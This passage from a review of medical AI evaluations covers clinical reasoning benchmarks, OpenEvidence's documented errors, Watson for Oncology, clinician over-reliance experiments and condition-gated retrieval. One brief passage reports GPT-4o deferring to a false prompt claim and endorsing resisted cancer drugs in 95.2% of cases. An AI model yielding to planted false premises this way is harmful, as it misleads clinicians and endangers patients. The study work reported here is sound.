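The most detailed study of the whole process is Med Evidence Bench, a set of 1,536 test items that Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, released in November 2026. Clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals wrote the items, which come in three kinds:

| Kind of item | Number | What the model receives | Range of scores |
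|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about what a named guideline recommends | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised case | 852 | A clinical question with only the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory case | 365 | A real patient's full laboratory report and a little background, with the clinical problem left unstated | 0.182–0.447 |

For both kinds of case, physicians broke the expected answer into separate points, weighted them by clinical importance and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. A model's score was the share of the available points it earned. An answer scored zero if it contained any of the dangerous errors on the physicians' list.

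Zhao and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models and two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence. On the 319 guideline questions, the strongest model got 1 wrong and the weakest got 8 wrong. OpenEvidence scored highest on the laboratory cases but still earned less than half of the points. It had ranked only seventh on the standardised cases, so a tool's rank on one kind of question poorly predicts its rank on another.

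For the laboratory cases, Zhao and colleagues also scored each stage of the reasoning. One case concerns the risk of liver scarring in a person with fatty liver disease. Doctors can estimate this risk with the FIB-4 index, which uses the patient's age, two liver enzymes (AST and ALT) and the number of platelets in the blood:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelets × √ALT)

An invented patient aged 68 has an AST of 36, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 240, which gives an index of (68 × 36) ÷ (240 × √36) = 1.7. The usual threshold for further tests is 1.3, but guidelines commonly use 2.0 for people aged 65 and over because the lower threshold flags too many healthy older people. The table shows what each stage would involve for this patient, along with the ten models' average score across all the laboratory cases.

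| Stage | In the liver example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Pick out the age, enzymes and platelets | 0.770 |
| Calculating | Work out that the index is 1.7 | 0.392 |
| Matching evidence | State the rule for reading the index and name its source | 0.165 |
| Applying evidence | Use the threshold for people of 65 and over, and conclude that the risk is low | 0.366 |
| Recommending | Suggest repeating the test later | 0.160 |
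| Avoiding critical errors | Avoid mistakes such as treating an untested value as normal | 0.955 |

The models usually identified which results mattered. They lost most of their points when connecting those results to a rule and a next step. The high score for avoiding critical errors is less reassuring than it looks, since an answer with little content will also contain few errors.

### What the low scores mean

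The score of 0.165 for matching evidence probably exaggerates the problem. Models had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, to earn these points, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model that reached the right conclusion without citing anything lost the points, and one that relied on equivalent international guidance may have too. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which suggests that they often used a rule without stating it or naming its source.

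The score for applying evidence, 0.366, is therefore a better guide to how often the models used the right rule, but physicians agreed less on it than on any other score. A language model graded the answers, and three senior physicians checked its grading by scoring one model's answers to 159 of the laboratory cases. Overall, the automated grader agreed with the physicians' majority grade about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

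Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Individual physicians' values ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for applying evidence and from 0.64 to 0.81 for matching it. Some of the points the models lost for applying evidence are therefore debatable, which is unsurprising because guideline panels also rely on judgement when they decide whether evidence fits a patient.

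A model didn't have to name a source to earn points for recommendations, so that requirement doesn't explain the low score there. But the physicians had specific next steps in mind, and a short answer has less room to mention them. When Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for shorter and longer answers, the score rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Adjusting for length didn't change the ranking on the laboratory cases, so length doesn't explain why some models did better than others on those cases, though it may partly explain why all of them scored low.

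Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians, so we don't know how doctors would score with the same laboratory report. They also did not test the general-purpose models with retrieval, which might have helped the models find and name sources. All the material was in Chinese, and scores could differ in other languages and health systems.

The test's design also limits what it can show about external validity. Before accepting a scoring point, physicians checked that the evidence behind it fitted the case, including the patient's age, other illnesses and medicines, the laboratory method and the country. They revised any point that didn't fit. This makes the scoring fair, but it also means that every case has evidence that applies to it, so a model could get full marks without ever recognising that a patient is unlike those studied.

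### Recommending drugs that a tumour resists

Many cancer drugs work only against tumours with particular mutations, and another mutation in the same gene can make the tumour resistant. For example, imatinib treats many leukaemias driven by the gene ABL1, but not those with the ABL1 mutation T315I. A model that has learned only the link between gene and drug will recommend imatinib even for patients with T315I.

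In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) tested for this mistake. They described a 62-year-old with advanced cancer, named the mutation and a proposed drug, and asked whether the drug suited that mutation. The model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, call the evidence insufficient or advise against it. The main analysis covered 312 cases in which the tumour resists the drug and 418 in which the drug works, using CIViC, a public database in which experts record how mutations affect treatment.

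The nine models in the main comparison endorsed the resisted drug, by recommending or suggesting it, in 21.8% to 81.4% of cases. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, had the highest rate, but it also endorsed 82.3% of the drugs that work. It agreed with most proposals, so its failure rate doesn't show whether it took account of the mutation.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore compared cases that involved the same gene and equally strong evidence:

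matched difference = endorsement when the drug works − endorsement when the tumour resists it

They averaged this difference over the groups that contained both kinds of case, giving more weight to groups with more resistance cases. A model that responds only to the gene gets a difference of about zero. The table shows five of the original nine models, plus GPT-5, which they added later. The first three columns are percentages of all cases, and the last is in percentage points.

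| Model | Endorsed a resisted drug | Strongly recommended a resisted drug | Endorsed a drug that works | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7 | 4.5 | 70.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 68.2 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5 | 20.8 | 69.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6 | 22.8 | 79.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 5.8 | 79.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4 | 19.2 | 82.3 | −2.1 |

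GPT-5 was much better than the older GPT-4o at telling the two kinds of case apart and made fewer mistakes, but it gave strong recommendations twice as often for drugs the tumour resisted. When GPT-4o was wrong, it mostly suggested considering the drug. The matched difference counts both answers as endorsement, so it doesn't reflect this difference in strength. A tumour specialist may well look further into a drug that an assistant only suggests considering, but has less reason to check a strong recommendation.

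The failure rates also depend on how certain the resistance is. A second database, OncoKB, independently recorded resistance in 41 of the 312 cases. Claude Opus 5 and three other models endorsed the drug in at most 2.4% of those cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommended it in 39%. In nearly half of the full set, the evidence of resistance comes only from laboratory research, and suggesting a drug for consideration may be reasonable when the evidence against it is that weak.

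Missing knowledge explains only part of the failure. In a separate question that didn't mention treatment, seven of the models identified the mutation as a cause of resistance in 63.5% to 88.5% of cases. Of the cases each model identified this way, Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 9.9% and GPT-4o in 60.5%. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou put the database's own statement about the mutation into the prompt, strong recommendations of resisted drugs fell to between 0.3% and 3.5% for all seven models. That statement comes close to giving the answer, but the result shows that the models could use the right evidence when it was in the prompt.

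False statements in the prompt also had a strong effect. When the prompt falsely said that GPT-4o had earlier found no resistance, the model endorsed the drug in 95.2% of the cases where it had in fact found resistance. An incorrect summary early in a conversation might similarly distort later advice, though the study did not test this.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou chose the matched difference after seeing that their preregistered analysis gave weak results, with only three of the nine models showing a significant effect. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o in how firmly they recommended resisted drugs doesn't depend on that choice, because it comes from simple counts. The study had no clinicians' answers for comparison.

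This study tests whether a model recalls and applies existing findings, or at least suggestive evidence, that the drug fails against such tumours. It does not cover patients who have not been studied, such as the severely frail, for whom there is no comparable finding about edoxaban. A model could therefore get every resistance case right and still tell the 88-year-old to expect less bleeding.

### Warnings that don't apply

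Models can also apply a warning to a patient it doesn't cover, as Lingshu-32B did with tramadol. To measure this, Hou and colleagues built MedPIC-Bench, a set of 467 questions based on published lists of drug warnings. Like the CondMedQA test, it checks whether models change their advice when the patient's details change. Some questions come in pairs whose patients differ in one fact, such as age or kidney function, so that a warning applies to only one of them.

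The 28 models averaged 63.6% on ordinary questions and 45.1% on those with a changed fact, and every model did worse on the changed questions. On average, they were right 57.7% of the time when the change made a warning apply, but 37.1% when it made the warning irrelevant. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both questions correctly in fewer than half of the pairs.

Hou and colleagues examined the wrong answers in which a model should have dropped a warning. In 85.6% of them, the model had mentioned the changed fact, so it usually noticed the fact and still answered wrongly. Part of the gap may come from the multiple-choice format, because "none of the above" is often the right answer once a warning no longer applies, and models may tend to avoid that option.

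The results also varied with the kind of fact about the patient. Models averaged 84.5% when the fact was pregnancy, a familiar reason to avoid many drugs, but 30.0% when the warning depended on another illness. The lower score matters for questions about older patients, who often have several illnesses.

These are errors of over-restriction. An assistant that made them might recommend half the standard dose of edoxaban for someone whose kidneys are only slightly impaired. Doctors already underdose many older patients on anticoagulants like edoxaban, and such an assistant would make this more common.

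### When the right answer is "no evidence"

An assistant also needs to recognise when the research doesn't answer a question. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, used GPT-4o to turn the abstracts of about 8,500 Cochrane reviews into questions with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 then answered them without seeing the abstracts. It was right 67.8% of the time, but its performance depended heavily on the correct answer:

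| Correct answer | Number of questions | Share GPT-5 recognised | Share correct when GPT-5 gave this answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 76% | 84% | 0.80 |
| No | 2,309 | 65% | 58% | 0.61 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 37% | 30% | 0.33 |

F1 combines the two percentages into one score between 0 and 1, and is high only if both are high.

The table suggests that GPT-5 often answered "no evidence", but mostly to the wrong questions. It correctly gave that answer to about 390 of the 1,054 questions without evidence. If those were 30% of its "no evidence" answers, it must have given about 1,300 of them, more than the 1,054 that would have been correct. Wang and Chen draw a slightly different conclusion, that GPT-5 tends to give confident answers and reports uncertainty too rarely. Pushing a model like this to report uncertainty more often could reduce over-extension but increase over-restriction.

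GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and the answer key has errors. When Wang and Chen checked 100 questions by hand, 86 fully agreed with their source. A review that finds no clear effect could also fit either "no" or "no evidence". The questions concern what a review concluded about a treatment, not whether that conclusion applies to a particular patient.

GPT-5 was also less accurate when reviews had fewer citations, answering 59.1% of questions correctly for the least cited reviews and 79.1% for the most cited. If studies of unusual patients are cited less than large trials, a model answering from memory will be less accurate about unusual patients, for whom specific evidence matters most.

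Retrieval can help if it finds the right source. Wang and Chen retested GPT-5 on 500 questions it had got wrong. It answered 79% correctly when given the abstract each question was based on, and 23% when given three abstracts from a PubMed search that left out that source. With an unrelated abstract, it answered 10% correctly, about as many as simply asking again might change by chance.

### Which step fails most

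Models seem to fail most often at finding the evidence that should decide a case and using it without being told to. Results from Med Evidence Bench support this, though its figure for matching evidence partly reflects whether models cite sources. The two studies in which researchers supplied the right evidence provide stronger support. With that evidence, strong recommendations of drugs affected by resistance almost disappeared, and GPT-5 corrected most of its earlier mistakes on the review questions. Supplying the evidence also signaled that it was relevant, so these experiments can't show whether the models had failed to find it or to recognize that it mattered.

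Models have less trouble noticing a patient's details, at least when these are few and clearly stated. But they also have serious trouble checking whether a rule applies to the patient, since they often kept a drug warning after noting the fact that made it irrelevant.

None of these studies directly measured whether an assistant recognises that a patient falls outside the available evidence, says so and adjusts its advice. Wang and Chen tested how models handle missing evidence, but did not include a patient. In the trial-matching study, models checked patients against eligibility criteria but gave no treatment advice. The other tests used cases with a known answer, which made marking possible but excluded unstudied patients. We therefore can't tell from these studies how often an assistant would give the same answer about edoxaban for the 88-year-old as for a healthier 72-year-old, or whether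 doctors would do any better.

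## What has been documented in tools that clinicians use

A few studies have looked at the answers clinicians get when they ask their own questions, rather than the ones researchers chose for those benchmarks. Most concern OpenEvidence, the retrieval-augmented tool that scored highest on the laboratory cases in Med Evidence Bench.

### What clinicians ask

In October 2026, Patel and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large study of what clinicians ask an AI assistant. It covers 271 million questions that over 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265 in that time.

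According to a Swiss doctor's summary of the study (Jeannot, 2026, *OpenEvidence*), 33.1% of the questions concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own field. External validity matters most for treatment questions, and doctors working outside their field are less likely to know which patients the trials left out. For example, a cardiologist may remember that few severely frail people took part in the DOAC trials, but a dermatologist probably won't.

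Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. These ties are less of a problem because the study only describes how the tool was used. It did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the questions by purpose and topic. Jeannot adds that most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or exam-style questions, so the tools' reliability on treatments and doses remains largely unknown.

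### Research that did not apply, and a wrong dose

The documented case closest to a population error comes from a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to the School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the team asked OpenEvidence a question about managing a miscarriage, and it summarised research that did not apply to that question.

This can easily happen with miscarriage. Doctors use the same two drugs, mifepristone and misoprostol, to treat a miscarriage and to end a continuing pregnancy, so a search for the drugs will find studies of both. A success rate from one group may not hold in the other. The School does not give this as the cause of the error, but a tool that applied one group's results to the other could mislead even while citing sound research on the right drug.

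The case counts as an external validity error unless the tool said that the studies concerned a different situation and explained why they might still be useful.

The team also found that OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. This case is better classed as a factual error, because the School describes a mistake in the dose itself. A wrong dose can be an external validity error when, for example, a tool recommends a dose that is safe for people with healthy kidneys to someone whose kidneys are failing. The distinction affects the remedy, because checking the answer against a drug reference would catch a dose that is wrong for everyone but might miss one that is wrong only for certain patients.

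According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health science librarians, a team reviewed the literature on OpenEvidence and ran its own specific drug-therapy questions. The notice says that earlier research had largely overlooked mistakes in how the tool summarises its sources. A few chosen questions can show that such mistakes happen, but they cannot establish how often.

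### Answers for an American clinic

The evidence on setting is more detailed. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), eleven clinicians in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions in mid-2025. Each question began with the clinician's institution, role, specialty and country. The clinicians then rated the answers to cases within their own field, producing 80 ratings.

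Of the tool's answers, 88% were judged completely or almost entirely accurate. But most of the references came from the United States and none came from the Global South, regardless of which country the clinician had named. When asked about a child with a fever in Kenya, the tool left malaria off its list of possible causes.

The malaria case is an external validity error, though it concerns a diagnosis and not the effect of a treatment. A list of possible causes of a child's fever should reflect how common each one is where the child lives, and the tool's input included the child's location, Kenya. If malaria causes 1 in 100,000 childhood fevers at one clinic and 1 in 10 at another, a doctor at the first can reasonably leave it off the list, but leaving it off at the second could lead to a child's death.

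The case also shows that an accuracy rating may be a poor measure of whether an answer fits the patient, because every sentence in an answer can be true even if the answer omits the most important possibility. The clinicians rated the answers lower for comprehensiveness, with 73% in the top two categories, and noted that answers often didn't account for regional guidelines.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared the American ratings with the others. The American clinicians agreed more strongly that the management plans followed guidelines (p = 0.017), and more often found local experts among the references. This comparison is weak because only three of the clinicians were American, and their 21 ratings are not independent. The clinicians also co-wrote the study, and each judged answers written for their own country, so some of the difference may reflect how strictly they marked. The findings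 about missing malaria and American references don't depend on this comparison.

Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), a librarian and a student library assistant at the University of Toronto, also write in *OpenEvidence* that the tool often answers as if the user practised in the United States, unless told otherwise. When they asked it about cervical screening guidelines for women aged 18 to 30, 12 of its 13 references were American. When they repeated the question a month later, 19 of 23 were. UpToDate, an older reference work written by experts, also relied mainly on American sources, but less heavily (50 of 74).

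An American reference is not always an error, since the results of a blood pressure drug trial in Ohio may also hold in Ontario. Screening advice is more likely to differ, because it depends on which test the local programme offers, how often, and what happens after an abnormal result. An answer that gives a Canadian doctor American screening advice without labelling it as American contains a setting error, even if it quotes the guideline correctly.

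The two evaluations disagree about whether naming the country helps. Martyniuk and McNeil say it brings more relevant results for Canada, but Benjamin and colleagues found it did not change where the evidence came from. The tool may have improved in the months between the evaluations. It may also have better access to Canadian guidelines than to Kenyan ones, in which case naming the country would help least where the gap is largest.

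### Watson for Oncology

Hospitals encountered this problem before language models. In the 2010s, IBM sold a system called Watson for Oncology to hospitals in several countries, including India, South Korea and China. It took a cancer patient's details and sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, had trained it.

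*Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou et al., 2019) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of Chinese specialists for 362 patients. A case counted as agreement if Watson had recommended the specialists' treatment or listed it for consideration. Agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer and slightly above 80% for lung and breast cancer, but only 12% for stomach cancer. Zhou and colleagues thought the main reasons were probably differences in how common the cancers are and in the drugs doctors use. For example, East Asian oncologists often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a chemotherapy drug not approved in the United States.

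Stomach cancer is much more common in East Asia than in the United States, so Chinese specialists had good reason to follow their own practice. But the rate of agreement doesn't measure correctness, because doctors can be wrong too, whether or not the system agrees with them. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found 93% agreement on breast cancer in India, which shows that the advice often matched practice there, but not that it was good for the patients.

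Watson's recommendations came largely from the judgement of specialists at one hospital, and the system gave advice suited to that hospital in places where the patients and available drugs were different. This was the same kind of error as applying trial results to patients unlike those in the trial, though it did not strictly involve extending trial results.

The best-known complaint about Watson was that it made unsafe recommendations, which STAT News reported in 2018 from internal IBM documents. In one case, the system suggested bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warned of fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test case, not a real patient. The system had failed to account for a known harm, which is a different error from over-extending a trial result to an unstudied patient.

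### What the cases say about frequency

Neither the Wisconsin case nor the JAMA study gives an error rate, because the first lacks a count of answers and the second lacks a count of errors. About 90 million of the questions in the JAMA study concerned treatment. If 1 in 10,000 answers applied a result too broadly, clinicians would have received 9,000 such answers, but if it was 1 in 100, they would have received 900,000. The published cases are consistent with either figure.

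Cases are also hard to check later. When Martyniuk and McNeil repeated their screening question, the second answer had ten more references than the first. A tool's answer to the same question may get better or worse over time, so an error that one team finds may be gone the next month.

Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors from healthcare providers, which may soon give hospitals more cases to examine. These reports can reveal new kinds of error but not how often errors occur, because people report only what they notice. Providers will probably notice a recommendation for a tenfold overdose, but they may see nothing to report in an accurate summary of a trial whose patients were healthier than their own.

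### The case for the tools

Tests that score every answer give a better idea of overall reliability. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes one such test, NOHARM, which the ARISE research network built from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Four tools made for clinicians, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. This gives doctors a good reason to prefer the clinical tools.

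Most of the severe errors were omissions of a critical recommendation. Some of these could be external validity errors, such as leaving out a blood test that a patient with weak kidneys needs, but the evaluation measures potential harm and does not sort errors by cause. It also would not penalize a tool for applying a trial result too broadly if the answer happened to suit the patient.

Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. Researchers at NYU Langone Health found in June 2026 that general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool on multiple-choice questions, simulated conversations and 100 questions from their own doctors. OpenEvidence objected that the general models could have seen the published questions and answers in training. The company then approached another group, whose physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on accuracy, source quality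 and three other measures. OpenEvidence had supplied the questions for that study, over 600 of them from its own users.

Both results may be right, since the NYU doctors tended to ask short questions and OpenEvidence's users had asked much longer ones. A short question about the 88-year-old with atrial fibrillation could leave out her frailty, which a longer one might mention. As Palmer describes them, neither comparison tested whether the models adjusted their advice when the evidence didn't cover the patient.

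*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, found that OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that a guideline answers, and that its accuracy varied in complex cases. This is roughly consistent with the tool being more reliable for typical patients than for unusual ones, though complex cases are also difficult for other reasons.

Without these tools, doctors would often rely on a quick search or a guess from memory. A tool that brings up a real guideline in seconds may prevent more errors than it causes. Doctors also don't normally leave the decision to the tool. Bagla et al. (2026) surveyed hospital doctors and found that they use AI mainly to supplement other sources and prefer a tool made for medicine. How much this protects against errors depends on whether doctors notice when the tool is wrong.

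### Whether the clinician catches the error

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels implied that the system had identified an effect modifier, but the drug worked equally well in both groups.

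For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
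| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the false label led physicians to withhold an effective drug from 44% of the "less sensitive" patients, who would have benefited as much as the others. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and rated it as fairly effective.

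The physicians' treatment rates help explain the first result. At those rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" ones (0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20%). The label seemed correct because the physicians had treated more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive". To discover the mistake, they would have had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

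That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. The ratings still differed by 20 points. Physicians had seen about twice as many "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, and they seem to have given these recoveries more weight than recoveries without the drug.

The experiments had no group of physicians who saw the patients without labels, so they can't show how much the labels worsened the ratings overall. They also don't show that the AI was what persuaded people. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to AI. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable were no more likely to follow it.

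The task was also artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no medical history or test results to weigh against the label, so it made sense to start by trusting it. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the system might have been sensible given so little information, and they advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. On the other hand, the physicians got clear feedback after every patient, which real practice seldom provides. For example, a doctor who gives edoxaban to a frail woman will never learn whether warfarin would have worked better for her.

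In an earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for instance, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on should have helped them spot the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

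Medical Economics describes a smaller test in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, including one that dismissed a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four, yet 18 said they trusted the AI's performance. A doctor could recognise these errors from general training. Over-extension should be harder to catch, because the doctor would have to know who was in the trial.

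Doctors can also trust AI too little. Palmer reports that the ARISE researchers randomly assigned physicians to use GPT-5.4, conventional resources or a tool of their choice. Those who used the AI did better on the safety test, but they gained less than they could have because they often ignored its good advice. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of everything could therefore lead them to ignore more good advice. They need to know which answers to doubt, and the usual aid is the list of references.

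### What a citation proves

References are the main selling point of tools like OpenEvidence. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 questions and confirmed none as invented, though the tool misattributed an abstract in three. This is an improvement on earlier language models, which often made up references.

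Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the claims. The systematic review found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. In an editorial published with the JAMA usage study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn that a tool may misread a reference it cites, or cite one that does not apply to the patient. The answers in Lotan and colleagues' study had an average of 33 references each, too many for a clinician to read between appointments.

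A doctor who does check may still become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the 88-year-old's doctor follows the link to ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48 and finds a large trial whose main result matches what the assistant said. This is reassuring, but it doesn't address severe frailty. The number of severely frail participants appears in a separate paper, published years after the main results. OpenEvidence now also gives its answers a letter grade, based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results, and a trial like ENGAGE would do well on both.

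The doctor may also have had edoxaban in mind before asking. The systematic review found that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinicians' decisions and seldom changed them. That is fine if the decision was sound, but if it extended the trial results too far, the doctor now has a reference to support the mistake.

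## How an assistant can be built and trained to respect the limits of evidence

A better answer about the 88-year-old would name the people the trial studied, say how she differs from them, judge whether the difference matters, and still help her doctor choose. It could read like this:

> Edoxaban is a reasonable choice if she is starting treatment, at 30 mg once a day because she weighs 52 kg. It will probably protect her from stroke about as well as warfarin. In four large trials, frail participants aged 75 or over who were used to warfarin-type drugs got nearly the same protection as everyone else. We don't know whether she would bleed less on edoxaban than on warfarin. ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48 included only 360 severely frail people, with 12 major bleeds on this regimen and 18 on warfarin, too few to tell. If she already takes warfarin without trouble, the evidence is against switching. What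 is her creatinine clearance, and has she ever had a serious bleed? ENGAGE excluded people with a clearance below 30 ml/min or a high risk of bleeding.

This answer is several times as long as the original, but every part of it could change what the doctor does. It extends the result on stroke and gives the reason, but it doesn't extend the result on bleeding, and it gives the counts so the doctor can see why. For the 72-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes, whom the trial covers well, two sentences would be enough, and a paragraph about frailty would only get in the way.

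A developer could instruct a model to write like this. That is easy, but models often break explicit rules, and asking for accuracy can make their summaries broader. The developer could instead build the comparison into the system or train the model to make it.

### Storing facts with their conditions

A basic RAG system has no separate step that compares the patient with the evidence. Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*, added one. Their method works as follows:

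1. A language model reads the source documents and writes down each fact as a link between two things, with a list of the conditions under which it holds.
2. The system joins these facts into a network, using a medical dictionary to merge synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".
3. When a question arrives, a model marks every condition in the network as true, false or unknown for this patient.
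4. The system starts from the things the question mentions and follows the links outward, skipping any fact that has a false condition.
5. It ranks the surviving chains of facts by their similarity to the question and gives the best three, with their source text, to the model that writes the answer.

The rule in step 4 is the "gate":

keep a fact if none of its conditions is false; otherwise drop it

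Parekh and colleagues give the example of a 68-year-old who has high blood pressure and narrowing of both renal arteries, which supply the kidneys. Lisinopril is a common first choice for high blood pressure, but it can cause kidney failure in such a patient.

| Stored fact | Conditions | For this patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril treats high blood pressure | Renal arteries not both narrowed; not pregnant | The condition on the arteries is false | Dropped |
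| Losartan treats high blood pressure | Renal arteries not both narrowed | False | Dropped |
| Amlodipine treats high blood pressure | None | Nothing to check | Kept |

The answer is therefore amlodipine. An ordinary network would contain all three treatments with equal standing. It might also contain the warning about lisinopril, but as a separate fact that the model would have to identify and apply by itself.

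### How well the gate works

To test the method, Parekh and colleagues made CondMedQA, a set of 100 questions in which a detail about the patient changes the right answer. For example, doctors usually treat Lyme disease with doxycycline but use amoxicillin during pregnancy. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers checked them. In 57 questions, the detail is another illness or a failing organ. The rest concern the choice of a scan or other test (23), groups such as pregnant women and children (16), and drug interactions or genetics (4).

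These are the results with GPT-5.2 writing the answers:

| Method | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No documents | 22 |
| Plain retrieval | 44 |
| Best rival method | 62 |
| Condition-Gated Reasoning with the gate removed | 57 |
| Condition-Gated Reasoning | 82 |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because only the gate differs. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that 25-point gap is about 12 points either way if we treat the two runs as independent, so the gate very probably helped.

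The other gaps are harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording after minor clean-up. Without documents, GPT-5.2 scored 22 and the far smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 30, which is hard to explain unless GPT-5.2 lost points for phrasing. The gains also shrank sharply with smaller models. Condition-Gated Reasoning beat step-by-step prompting by 6 points with Qwen2.5 14B and by 2 with LLaMA. On a score that gives credit for partly matching words, LLaMA did worse with Condition-Gated Reasoning than with step-by-step prompting.

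The answer key has weaknesses too. Three annotators with medical expertise reviewed 30 questions and all agreed on the answer's accuracy for only two thirds of them. One question asks which tuberculosis drug "should be replaced" in a patient taking certain HIV drugs. The model said rifampin, which is right as the question is worded, but the key gives the replacement, rifabutin.

Every method also received the two articles that contained the answer, so the test left out the search, where medical RAG systems often fail. Ranking still caused 11 of the gated system's 18 errors. In these cases, the network contained the right fact, but the system didn't rank it in the top three. For a question about scrub typhus in pregnancy, the system had stored azithromycin as the treatment for pregnant women, but the top-ranked chains led to doxycycline, which the model recommended. Parekh and colleagues suggest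 ranking facts partly by how well their conditions match the patient. This might also raise the ranking of evidence about frail patients that a similarity search places too low.

### Why "unknown" is a problem

The gate drops a fact only when a condition is false, not when it is unknown, so the method is good at catching stated contraindications but can miss unstudied patients.

Suppose the system reads the main ENGAGE report and stores "edoxaban causes less major bleeding than warfarin", on the conditions that the patient has atrial fibrillation and at least a moderate risk of stroke. The 88-year-old meets both conditions, so the system treats the fact as applying to her. It doesn't check her frailty, because the trial had no rule about frailty and the stored fact therefore has no condition for it. If the system had also stored the trial's limit on kidney function, it couldn't tell from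 the clinician's question whether she meets it, and would still treat the fact as applying to her.

It would be worse to block every fact that has a condition the patient isn't known to meet. A clinician's question may mention five things about the patient, while a trial may have 30 eligibility criteria. Nearly every trial would be excluded, and the assistant could tell clinicians almost nothing about any patient.

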